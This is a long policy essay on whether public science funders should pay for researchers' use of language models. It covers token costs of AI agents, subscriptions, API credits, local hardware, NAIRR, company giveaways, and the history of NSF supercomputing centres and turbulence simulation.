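# Should science funders pay for researchers' AI use? Language-model tokens, local hardware and the supercomputing precedent

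## What researchers are asking science funders to pay for

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Scientists in many fields now use them to write code, read the literature, analyse data and, in mathematics, find proofs. The chips that run the models are expensive, and the companies with the strongest models charge for their use. Public science funders could pay for this. In the United States, the funder is often the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine.

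The people calling for wider access tend to make broad arguments. On a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned of a "tokenocracy" in which only people with tokens and chips can do the research that holds AI companies to account. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access. Frazier is concerned with oversight of AI companies and Wheeler with society at large, but a chemist who wants help with data analysis is making a smaller request, which needs its own justification.

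### Tokens, and why agents use so many of them

A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one. AI companies use tokens to measure and bill for both the text sent to a model and the text it produces. Rosalsky (2026), in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, compares the token to the unit on an electricity bill. Through 2025, AI companies mostly sold business access at a flat price per seat, according to Clinical Leader (2026), and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic moved much of it to per-token charges.

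Researchers who want help with their science are asking funders to pay for inference, which means running a trained model to get output. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes it as "the computing that lets models answer your questions". Training is the earlier computing that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it. A funder would have to pay for training to build a rival to ChatGPT, but researchers can use existing models with inference alone.

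How much inference a scientist needs depends mostly on whether they use the model for chat or as an agent. In a chat, the model answers a question, and the person thinks before asking another. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with a task and tools such as file search or code execution. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to a record, and then the software feeds the whole record back into the model to get the next action. The loop can run for hours without human input.

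The expense comes from sending the whole record back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 50,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software-repair tasks, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question and answer. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 3.7 million tokens per repair for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running one of the company's smaller models. About 98% of them were cache reads, meaning text that the provider had already processed and kept. Providers charge less for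 cached text, so the cost rises less steeply than the token count, but Bai and colleagues found that input was still the main cost even with caching switched on.

They also found that nobody can predict what a given job will cost. Across four runs at the same task, the most expensive typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human experts' ratings of difficulty predicted token use poorly, as did the models' own forecasts, which were too low. Spending more didn't reliably help, because accuracy tended to peak at a moderate cost and then level off. These results come from programming tasks, and an ecologist's agent would produce different numbers. But it would work in the same loop, so a researcher who writes "AI agents, $5,000" into a grant budget is, for now, mostly guessing.

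Some of the demand is waste. Sepidband and colleagues had their agent plan each repair on a diagram of the program's structure before editing the code. In one example, this reduced the model calls for a repair from 50 to 17 and the tokens from 2.70 million to 0.53 million. Across their tests, the savings ranged from under a tenth to about two thirds, with no significant change in how many problems the agent solved. A lab's current token bill is therefore weak evidence of what it needs.

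### Four things a funder could buy

The simplest purchase is a personal subscription. The researcher pays a flat monthly fee to use a company's chat application, usually with some agent tools, up to a limit the company sets. This is very good value for one person working at a keyboard. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) estimates that the use covered by a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at per-token prices. But the company can withdraw that discount. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering subscribers' use of an outside agent tool called OpenClaw and began billing that use by the token. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic manager explaining that the subscriptions "weren't built for" such heavy patterns of use. Subscriptions are also meant for individuals, so they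 don't suit a lab that wants to build a model into its own analysis software and run 40,000 documents through it overnight.

API (application programming interface) access lets a lab's own programs use a company's model over the internet. The company bills by the token, with no upper limit unless someone sets one. Much useful scientific work needs this kind of access. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from CatalystNeuro, a company that builds software for neuroscience data, points out that many jobs, such as reading every paper on a topic, need a good-enough model run many thousands of times rather than the most capable one. API access is also how companies usually sell the use of their strongest models inside scientific programs. The researcher sends text to the company's machines and gets an answer back, but doesn't get the model itself. Nobody outside the company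 can therefore inspect how the model produced the answer, or keep a copy so that a colleague can repeat the study after the company has retired that version.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. A third possible purchase is therefore local hardware, meaning computers with AI chips that a research group or university owns. The data then stay on site, which ESIIL, an environmental data science centre at the University of Colorado Boulder, considers especially important for data that are unpublished, regulated, about human subjects or under Indigenous governance. The group can also keep using the same version of a model, modify it or examine its internal workings.

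In exchange, the group has to maintain the system itself. ESIIL lists many chores, including drivers, backups, security and user accounts. It also gives a sensible rule of thumb that one researcher can often get a local model working, a lab can often maintain a small server, and a service for a whole university needs professional staff. Memory also limits which models a group can run. West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier* (2026), a monthly newsletter, noted in August an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model needs 2,400 gigabytes of memory just to load. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, academic researchers in the H100 era who had any access to such chips typically had between one and eight, and eight hold 640 gigabytes in total. Smaller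 open-weight models fit comfortably, so groups that run models locally will often use a weaker one than the best available for download.

The fourth option is a shared public service, in which a publicly funded centre runs open-weight models for many researchers. ESIIL places institutional hosting between a group's own server and the commercial cloud, and its examples include campus research clouds and national systems such as Jetstream2 and Delta. A centre can afford staff and large machines that a single lab can't, and the machines sit idle less because labs are busy at different times. Researchers give up some control, because the centre decides which models to run and who has to wait. They also can't use Claude or ChatGPT this way, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release those models' parameters.

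### How the money reaches a scientist

In the United States, the university usually submits the grant proposal and budget, and the funder pays the university rather than the scientist. Direct costs are expenses the university can tie to one project, such as a student's salary or a trip to a field site. Indirect costs are shared overhead, such as buildings, libraries and the accounts office, which the university charges to the grant as a percentage of certain direct costs. NSF's *Chapter II*, the agency's instructions for preparing a proposal, has one section for the budget and its justification and another for facilities and equipment. The 2024 edition of NSF's guide had separate budget lines for equipment and "other direct costs".

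A server looks like equipment, and a bill for tokens looks like another direct cost. A subscription is harder to classify, because the same person will use it for the funded project, another project and writing exam questions. The rules are also changing. Granted's *NSF Grants* reports that NSF sent revised grant guidance to the White House budget office on 28 October 2026.

Funders can also award computing resources instead of money. These awards, called allocations, give researchers machine time or credits after a review. ACCESS, the NSF programme that shares out time on national research computers, works this way. The funding-listings company Granted says that one ACCESS tier requires a three-page proposal, and that proposals for the largest tier are reviewed twice a year, with no cash award. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme, gives researchers AI computing,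 models and data.

### Two groups of users

Researchers who study AI models and researchers who use them in other sciences both say they need "AI access", but they often mean different things by it.

Researchers who study how models work need access to the models' internal computations as well as their outputs. NSF is paying for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform based at Northeastern University that provides this access to large models running on DeltaAI, an AI cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Other researchers test models from the outside. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team that uncovered a security risk involving attacks on AI systems themselves. Outside testing has to include the proprietary models that people use, so API access matters to these researchers too.

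Who provides the access also matters. A researcher who looks for faults in a company's model while using that company's free credits is in an uncomfortable position. Public computing avoids this problem, but not every threat to researchers' independence. Brandi Geurkink, head of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew (2025) that government-sponsored computing helps researchers as long as there are measures to protect the independence of their work.

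The second group treats the model as an instrument. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a University of Illinois team that is using cloud computing to make science videos accessible to deaf and hard-of-hearing learners. Mathematics is currently the most dramatic case. Sasha Rakhlin, who directs MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, told Koperniak (2026), in *3 Questions*, that experienced researchers can now pursue questions that used to be too technically demanding. He thinks that how fast AI progresses in a discipline depends heavily on how quickly and reliably people can check the output. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program, but checking a claim about a coral reef may take a season at sea. If Rakhlin is right, the benefit of a token will vary greatly between departments. Fields outside the mathematical sciences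 can benefit too, though. The historian Humphries (2026), in *No More Muddling Through*, writes that models can now replicate human research processes from end to end, though he adds that he isn't calling this a good thing.

Most of these users want good answers at a price they can afford and have no interest in a model's internals. Some of them have data that they can't send to a company. If a funder designs its scheme around AI researchers, it may buy hardware that a historian doesn't know how to run. But subscriptions don't help researchers who need to examine a model's internals.

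### What money can buy in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to the strongest models on the market but do not release the parameters. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and researchers cannot buy access to those with an ordinary grant.

Companies do research with such models themselves. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, not yet released, to work on mathematical problems, and published solutions to ten that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It put the cost of each at under $2,000 of tokens, at the prices of a model already on sale. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution. A funder therefore can't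 treat $2,000 as the average price of a solution. Days before OpenAI published, Anthropic had described cryptography research that used $100,000 of tokens.

How much the lag of a few months matters depends on the job. It hardly matters for bulk reading of papers, which is also getting cheaper. CatalystNeuro estimates that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Someone trying to prove a hard theorem wants the best model there is, and access to the best models is less secure. West Virginia University reported in August that Anthropic was rationing access to Claude because it had run short of computing power, and Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects access to the strongest models to become scarce and selective.

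Anyone judging a funder's plan therefore has to decide whether the funder should pay at all and, if so, for which users, for which of the four kinds of access, and through a grant budget or an allocation. The first question is whether researchers need the money. Companies already give some access away. *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's offer of free use to 100,000 researchers through 2027. If that offer covers most of what scientists want, funders have less left to buy. The next question is whether supercomputing is a good precedent. American taxpayers have long paid for supercomputers, and two fields that used them heavily are computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of fluid flow numerically, and lattice QCD, which calculates the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time. Advocates of public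 money for tokens can cite both, but language models may differ from supercomputers in ways that undermine the comparison. If the comparison holds, the remaining questions are which form of access is cheapest for a given amount of use, what science the money yields, and by what route and on what terms funders should pay.

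## Checking what access researchers already have

American scientists can already get a lot of AI access without requesting grant money for it. The federal government has a programme that provides computing, some universities have bought licences for their staff, and AI companies have been giving away tens of thousands of subscriptions since the summer of 2026. A funder should pay only for what these sources don't cover, so it needs to know what each one provides and on what terms.

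### NAIRR and the regional hubs

NSF launched NAIRR, its national AI resource for researchers, as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data, software and models, and research teams and teachers apply for allocations. After two years, NSF counted 13 federal agencies and 28 private-sector contributors. NSF says the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators, probably the same group with the teachers added.

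Nine hundred people in two and a half years is only about 30 a month for the whole country, but many of them are doing big jobs. The AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture used NAIRR machines to train a model that identifies crop pests on 134 million captioned pictures. A team at UC San Diego is building a model that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Cornell University used a NAIRR startup allocation to train and test AI systems on untangling virtual ropes.

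All five projects that NSF highlighted at the two-year mark involve building or studying AI models, rather than using an existing model as a research tool. NSF chose them as showcases, so they're weak evidence about the several hundred others. Still, they fit NAIRR's application process. Writing a proposal and waiting for a decision makes sense for a researcher who wants a large block of computing time, but much less sense for one who wants $100 a month of tokens to clean up field data.

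On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

The award doesn't appear to pay for any machines or tokens. Bruch says the center will coordinate the contributors, integrate their resources, build a single national web portal, train and support users, run a user forum, make parts of the pilot permanent, and identify what stops people from using AI in their research. Those tasks need staff and software, and the computing comes from elsewhere. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas center, expects NAIRR users who need large machines to get them from the NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which his center also leads.

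So the award should make the pool easier to use but not bigger, and the $35 million shouldn't be counted as public money for inference. It may still be a good use of $7 million a year, because a biologist who has never used a supercomputer may well get more from a person who answers email than from another thousand hours on a chip.

In August 2026 NSF announced another programme, the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which does aim to add computing and has $100 million to spend. NSF expects to make about ten awards in each round, typically of $4 million to $12 million each over five years, with no more than one per state or multi-state region. States, universities, companies and foundations are to contribute as well. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice to its researchers, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*,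 gives two deadlines, 4 November 2026 and 3 November 2027. The first proposals therefore went in a month ago, and no scientist is using a hub yet.

The hubs will have modest budgets. If NSF makes ten awards in each of the two rounds, the $100 million averages $5 million a hub, or $1 million a year for a whole state or region, before anyone else's contribution. Some of that will go on training people. A hub could run open-weight models for every lab in its state, a shared public service that a chemist could use, or it could spend everything on machines for people who train their own models. How the hubs are used will depend largely on which proposals NSF picks.

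### What the companies give away

OpenAI opened its programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, on 29 July 2026. It planned to reach 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), first-round recipients got a year of roughly what OpenAI sells as its $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), in an update of 10 August, reported more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI held a lottery for the first 10,000 places.

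The 65,000 figure needs some care, especially as anyone lobbying for public money will want to quote it as evidence of unmet need. It assumes that every applicant would have filled every seat, because OpenAI let each successful applicant invite up to four collaborators and 13,000 times five is 65,000. The applications show how many researchers wanted ChatGPT Pro for free, which doesn't tell us how many can't do their work without it. People will sign up for a free product that normally costs $200 a month even if they already have it, and some of the 13,000 surely had a subscription.

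The lottery is also out of date. In November, OpenAI raised its target to 200,000 researchers worldwide and announced 50,000 first-come, first-served grants, opening on 23 November (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*). Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the round could reach 150,000 people. By then 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). Fifty thousand grants is nearly four times the number of applications in August. Demand may have grown since, but it's no longer safe to assume that an eligible scientist who wants a free seat will fail to get one.

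New recipients get ChatGPT Plus instead of Pro. Plus is cheaper and has lower usage limits. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI justified the switch by noting that most pilot participants' usage would have fitted within those limits.

Anthropic has been giving researchers free API credits for longer, through the AI for Science programme it started in May 2025 and aimed mainly at biology. Under the older terms, it gave up to $20,000 over six months and reviewed applications monthly. DIGIT, a technology news site, describes a separate call in summer 2026 for up to 50 projects, with up to $30,000 in credits each, to run from September to December. In August, Anthropic raised the general limit to $50,000 per project and opened the programme to other sciences. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 partner organisations and research groups and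 reports that Anthropic has supported hundreds of projects so far.

Anthropic also opened 10,000 subscription seats for scientists in August, on terms set out in its *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). The head of a lab applies and can then add members, up to 25 seats in all. Standard seats are free, and Premium seats, with five times the usage, cost $15 a month each. Each month Anthropic adds $20 in API credits for a Standard seat and $100 for a Premium one, up to $500 per lab. A lab with five Premium seats would pay $75 a month for its subscriptions and also get $500 in credits. It's hard to see how a funder could beat that price. But the initial 10,000 seats would cover only 400 labs if each lab filled all 25.

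| | OpenAI: ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Anthropic: Team plan for scientists | Anthropic: AI for Science credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What you get | Three Plus seats | 1 to 25 seats per lab, plus up to $500 a month in API credits | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project |
| For how long | Up to 12 months | 12 months, then the price at that time | Six months under the older terms |
| Who can apply | Faculty and postdocs in seven fields who have published in the past three years | Heads of labs at universities and nonprofits, in the sciences, mathematics, computing, engineering and related fields | Any researcher, subject to a review of merit and biosecurity |
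| Your data | No training on it by default; OpenAI may study how you use ChatGPT | No training on it by default | The terms of the account that holds the credits; recipients also give surveys and interviews |

The data terms are better than many scientists probably fear. Neither company trains its models on what researchers type into these subscriptions unless they agree. But OpenAI reserves the right in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* to study recipients' use, including by combining their data with public information about them, and promises to publish only aggregate results. The text also still goes to the company's machines, so the offer is no use to a lab whose ethics board or data provider forbids that.

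Anthropic sets more conditions on its credits. Under the programme's rules, Anthropic chooses the recipients at its sole discretion and can cancel the programme at any time, and recipients give up any claim against the company if it does. Recipients also let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising, worldwide and forever. These conditions would be strange for a science agency to set, though they are fairly ordinary for a company giveaway.

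OpenAI also gives API credits to qualifying projects through its Researcher Access Program, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The program is separate from the free ChatGPT seats.

The largest pledges go to the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's effort to build a national AI platform for science. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnerships* puts the company's share at $150 million over three years.

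Little of this is likely to reach an individual scientist's lab. Companies set the value of their own donations, and a credit costs the company that issues it less than its face value. The consortium also works on a particular set of challenges and isn't meant for small projects outside them, such as an ecologist and one student studying frogs. Large teams that wanted a share of a related $293 million in federal funding had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson notes that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the members of the first 278 winning teams.

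### How much of the need is left

One could argue that public funding is unnecessary because AI companies are already competing for scientists as users, so a funder would only pay for something OpenAI would have given away. This argument is stronger than it was in July, and the best evidence for it is how little AI most scientists use.

According to OpenAI, roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and they send about 8.4 million messages, or between six and seven each. The group presumably includes students and engineers as well as academics, but the average doesn't suggest that many of them are reaching their usage limits. The finding about Plus supports the same conclusion. If most of the people keen enough to apply for free Pro access in the first weeks would have fitted within the cheaper plan, the average chemist would too.

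*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants in the programme. For the average scientist, reading and writing made up more than half of the messages. People mostly do these tasks interactively, and a subscription handles them well. All three authors work for OpenAI or have a paid contract with it, which is a reason for some caution, though it is also how they got the data.

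Counts of people or messages are a poor guide to cost, which depends on tokens. OpenAI found that even researchers in the top fifth of AI use within their field aimed just under 7% of their requests at tasks that would take a person four hours or more, against 3.5% for the rest. But suppose a lab gives one job in a hundred to an agent and does the other 99 by chat. If the agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens per job as chat, the ratio Bai and colleagues measured for programming, it accounts for more than 90% of the lab's tokens. I think it's probably true both that most scientists need little and that a few demanding jobs use most of the tokens.

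OpenAI's data is also of little use for studying work done outside ChatGPT. A study of chat messages will miss a lab that runs 40,000 documents through an API overnight, as well as a lab that gave up on doing so because it couldn't afford it.

A funder would want to survey researchers in general, including those who never applied for anything, to find out what access they already have. Theunknowns are which models they can use now, who pays, whether they have dropped or shrunk a project because of the cost, and whether rules about data kept them from using a company's model at all. A count of applications can't provide this information, and neither can a study of people who already have a license. Stanford HAI's figure for the number of chips academics had is out of date, and it measures access to hardware for AI research, not whether a geologist, for example, can afford Claude.

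So the size of the gap in access is unclear. It is easier to tell what kinds of access are missing, because the terms of the free offers show their limits.

They cover only a limited amount of use. A lab on Anthropic's Team plan can get at most $6,000 a year in API credits, and it pays standard rates for use beyond what its seats include. At what OpenAI spent on each of its mathematical solutions, $6,000 might pay for three, not counting failed attempts. The maximum AI for Science award is $50,000, which is a lot for most research groups but half of what Anthropic spent on tokens for its own cryptography work. Researchers whose projects need an agent running for months can apply for credits, but they can't plan on getting them.

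OpenAI accepts applications from only seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. Economists and sociologists can't apply, although NSF funds both. Graduate students can't apply either, but they can take part as someone's collaborator. Anthropic's credits are open to any researcher, so they help some of the people OpenAI excludes, but only those who win a competition.

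The free offers are poorly suited to researchers who study AI models. Anthropic's older terms for its credits did not include access to unreleased models or fine-tuning (further training a model on one's own data). They also did not exempt red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) from the usage policy, so a researcher who did too much of it could trigger the company's enforcement process. NAIRR suits these researchers much better, and much of its work seems to be for them.

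Public money wouldn't remove every limit, however, because some researchers also need permission to use stronger models. When Anthropic announced the free seats in August, it restricted biologists and chemists to its Opus models, because its stronger Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development whose answers could also help someone build a weapon. The company was working with the US government on a separate access scheme for life scientists.

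People most often overlook the time limits on these offers. Anthropic's free seats last 12 months, then renew at the price in effect at that point unless the lab cancels. OpenAI's new grants last up to 12 months. The earliest free seats will start to run out in the summer of 2027, and the large batch from OpenAI's November round will follow from late that year. A doctoral project takes several years, longer than either offer lasts. Once a lab has built its analysis around Claude and trained its students to use it, the lab will find it hard to stop and will look to its grants to pay. The companies may well renew the offers, since they have expanded them so far, but neither has promised to. Anthropic has also reserved the right to change or end its plan at any time, though labs already on it would keep their price until their 12 months are up.

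Buying a chat subscription for every scientist on an NSF grant in 2027 would mostly replace the companies' gifts with public spending, and the companies might then stop giving. Some scientists also have access through their university. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Edu to institutions, and Anthropic tells labs to ask their university first if it has its own Claude agreement. If the university pays for that licence out of shared overhead, federal grants may already be covering part of it as an indirect cost.

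The companies' free offers are less use to researchers who use APIs heavily, work in fields the companies leave out, or have data that can't leave the building. Heavy API users have to compete for free access, which is capped, while coverage of the omitted fields is patchy and the offers don't cover data that must stay on site at all. NAIRR could in principle serve all three groups, but at 30 projects a month it would have to become a very different programme. The comparison with supercomputing is worth making for these needs, because scientists in the 1980s couldn't get supercomputers free from the manufacturer either.

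## How public supercomputing was set up and what fluid dynamics did with it

IBM used to sell computers to universities at a large discount, and NSF had a programme that paid for campus computing. Both ended around 1972. IBM stopped its discounts because of pressure from the Justice Department and competitors. Ten years later, very few American academics could use a supercomputer (one of the fastest scientific computers of its day).

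### The shortage of the early 1980s

The mathematician Peter Lax (1982) chaired the panel that argued for public funding of supercomputing. Its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* notes that no American university got a CDC 7600, the best scientific computer of the early 1970s, though researchers at several foreign universities could use one. Weapons designers, fusion researchers and atmospheric scientists had national machines because the agencies responsible for those fields had bought them. Fields that tried to pay for computing out of individual research grants had almost nothing.

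The panel thought this was a flaw in how grants work, because a scientist who spends grant money on computing has less for students and postdocs. Lax argued that grants couldn't sustain large computers, or other big instruments, "where their costs must compete with that of scientific personnel". Robert Gillespie of the University of Washington, in a paper printed with the report, warned that putting all the new money into grants would scatter it. Grants could buy equipment but were poorly suited to covering years of running costs, so researchers tended to buy their own small machines even when sharing a big one would have served them better.

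At the time, the University of Minnesota and Colorado State University each had a supercomputer with time to spare, and a few companies rented out supercomputer time. Lax attributed the lack of academic customers to a shortage of money for computing services, high prices and poor networks.

Some of them travelled instead. Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, ran his calculations at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, or in Germany, according to NCSA, the supercomputing centre he later founded. In his paper for the Lax panel, Smarr described visits of a few days to a few months, with 100-hour working weeks. Sometimes visitors couldn't look at their output until they had left.

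Kenneth Wilson, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist (1982) who had started the field of lattice QCD, saw a problem with simply buying more machines. He wrote that theorists can fill any computer, and asked why anyone should provide $100 million of capacity if theorists will complain just as much as they would with $10 million.

Wilson proposed two levels of service. Every qualified theorist would get as much time as they could use on cheap machines, without applying, so that students could experiment without using up their group's allowance. Supercomputers would go to a few programs that needed a whole machine, perhaps for a week each. These programs would have to be ready to run, scientifically urgent and likely to produce something useful. NSF didn't build exactly this system, but its current one also has light rules for small users and makes large users compete for time.

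### NSF builds its centres

NSF asked for $20 million for fiscal 1985 and Congress gave it $41.46 million (roughly $125 million in today's prices), according to a 1995 review of the programme, *Report of the Task Force* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues).

NSF started by buying supercomputer time, at first from Purdue, Minnesota and Boeing. Researchers were slow to use it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Supercomputers Government Plans and Policies* (1986) records that researchers had used only 5,000 of the 22,000 hours NSF allocated in fiscal 1985 by the end of the year. NSF budgeted $9.7 million for this phase that year, or about $440 per hour allocated and more than $1,900 per hour used. Use then rose to over 1,000 hours a month. Few academics had ever programmed a supercomputer, so the slow start didn't prove that they had no need for one.

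In 1985 and 1986 NSF set up five centres of its own, at Cornell, Illinois, San Diego, Pittsburgh and near Princeton, and planned to spend about $200 million on them over five years. The earlier suppliers lost out, and Dawson's *Minnesota Center Loses NSF Funds* reported that Minnesota's centre got two days' notice that its funding was over. The Princeton centre, with NSF's encouragement, had bet on a new computer from a company called ETA. ETA failed, and NSF closed the centre after a review.

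The other four attracted many users. insideHPC's *Smarr on "the good, the bad, and the ugly"* (2009) gives an estimate of about 100 academic supercomputer users in the country before the centres opened. By the mid-1990s there were 7,000 to 8,000 a year. Most of them used very little, however. In 1994, 332 people, or 4% of users, accounted for 64% of the computing. The heaviest users also changed over time. Only 14 of the 50 heaviest-using project leaders in early fiscal 1995 had been in the top 50 three years before.

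NSF's budget for the four centres had reached $70.9 million by 1995, according to the Computing Research Association, but the centres cost more than that. Bement and colleagues found that their total budgets were about twice what NSF paid under its main agreements with them. Computer manufacturers contributed the most after NSF, providing discounts, equipment and staff worth 34% to 57% of NSF's share, depending on the year.

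Researchers paid nothing for supercomputer time, and some critics thought this distorted their choices: a scientist might use a Cray because it was free, when a cheaper workstation or another graduate student would have done more for the research. The task force replied that a workstation bought with an NSF grant is also free to its user, and said there was little evidence of such distortion. Nearly everyone who used the centres also had a powerful workstation.

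The task force also considered a voucher scheme known as "green stamps". NSF's scientific divisions would have given grant holders vouchers to spend at whichever centre they liked. This would have made the centres compete and shown how much computing each discipline wanted when it had to choose. But some supporters wanted to turn the vouchers into ordinary cash eventually, and the task force feared that researchers would then spend the money on immediate needs and nobody would pool enough for a large machine. It liked the scheme's aims but instead recommended that NSF keep funding centres, hold a new competition for them and expect fewer winners.

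Two partnerships, led from Illinois and San Diego, won that competition in 1997. In 2001 NSF put $53 million into TeraGrid, which connected computers at four sites through a fast network and later added more sites. XSEDE replaced it in 2011 with an initial award of $121 million over five years. Several studies have tried to estimate XSEDE's financial return. ACCESS took over in September 2022 with $52 million for its first five years. The XSEDE and ACCESS budgets have mostly covered services that help scientists use the computers, such as applications, accounts and user support. NSF pays for the computers through separate awards.

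### Why turbulence needs so much computing

Physicists have known the equations of fluid flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, since the nineteenth century, but nobody can solve them by hand for most real flows. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) programs divide the space into a grid, calculate the velocity and pressure at each point, and then advance the flow by a small time step.

Turbulent flows take a lot of computation to simulate. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, until the eddies are so small that viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, turns their motion into heat. The range of eddy sizes grows with the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed of the flow, L its size and ν the viscosity, so it is widest in fast, large flows of thin fluids.

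A direct numerical simulation resolves every eddy, down to the smallest. Its cost follows from a few steps:

- The largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest, so the grid needs about that many points in each direction.
- Space has three dimensions, so the total number of points grows as (Re^(3/4))³ = Re^(9/4).
- Fluid shouldn't cross more than about one grid cell in a time step. A finer grid therefore needs shorter steps, and the number of steps grows as Re^(3/4).
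- Total work is points times steps, or Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³.

Doubling the Reynolds number takes about 4.8 times as many points and 1.7 times as many steps, which is 8 times the work. Raising it tenfold takes about 178 times as many points and 5.6 times as many steps, or 1,000 times the work. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a researcher has to wait about 15 years to reach ten times the Reynolds number in the same machine time.

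An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number in the tens of millions, while the first simulation described below reached 3,300. By the cube rule, simulating the wing the same way would take roughly a trillion times as much work. Aircraft designers therefore use approximate methods, which leave out the small eddies or replace them with a formula. These methods were already valuable in 1982, when Lax reported that computer-aided design had produced a wing section with 40% less drag than sections designed by earlier experimental methods, and that Boeing and Airbus had designed the wings of the 767 and the A310 computationally. The panel estimated that designing a whole aircraft this way would take machines about 100 times as powerful.

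Direct simulation is mainly useful for studying how turbulence works and checking designers' formulas. Researchers can use it like a wind tunnel in which they can measure everything everywhere at once, though only at modest Reynolds numbers.

### What the simulations found

John Kim, Parviz Moin and Robert Moser published the first direct simulation of fully developed turbulent flow in a channel in 1987. Working at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, they used a Cray X-MP supercomputer to simulate the flow between two flat walls on a grid of 192 × 129 × 160 points, or just under 4 million.

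Their results mostly agreed with laboratory measurements but differed near the wall, where it is hard to measure the flow without disturbing it. The simulation also provided statistics that nobody had measured, including how pressure fluctuates inside the fluid. A year later, Nagi Mansour, Kim and Moin used the same data to work out, term by term, how turbulence gains and loses energy near a wall. Engineers' models contain a formula for each of those terms, and until then modellers had largely been guessing at some of the formulas. Several proved inaccurate close to the wall, where drag comes from.

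In 2015 Myoungkyu Lee and Moser simulated the same kind of channel at about 45 times the Reynolds number, using Mira, a Department of Energy supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Their grid had 10,240 × 1,536 × 7,680 points, or about 121 billion, some 30,000 times as many as in 1987. The 9/4 rule predicts an increase of about 5,000 times from the higher Reynolds number alone, and about 15,000 times once the new channel section, which was three times as large, is included. The rule is therefore only a rough guide for flows along walls, which need extra points near the surface.

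Theory from the 1930s predicts a layer in which the average speed rises with the logarithm of the distance from the wall. Engineers rely on this relationship to estimate friction, but experimenters had long disagreed about the constant in the formula. Earlier simulations had been too small to show the layer clearly. Lee and Moser's simulation, at a higher Reynolds number, showed it plainly, with a constant of 0.384.

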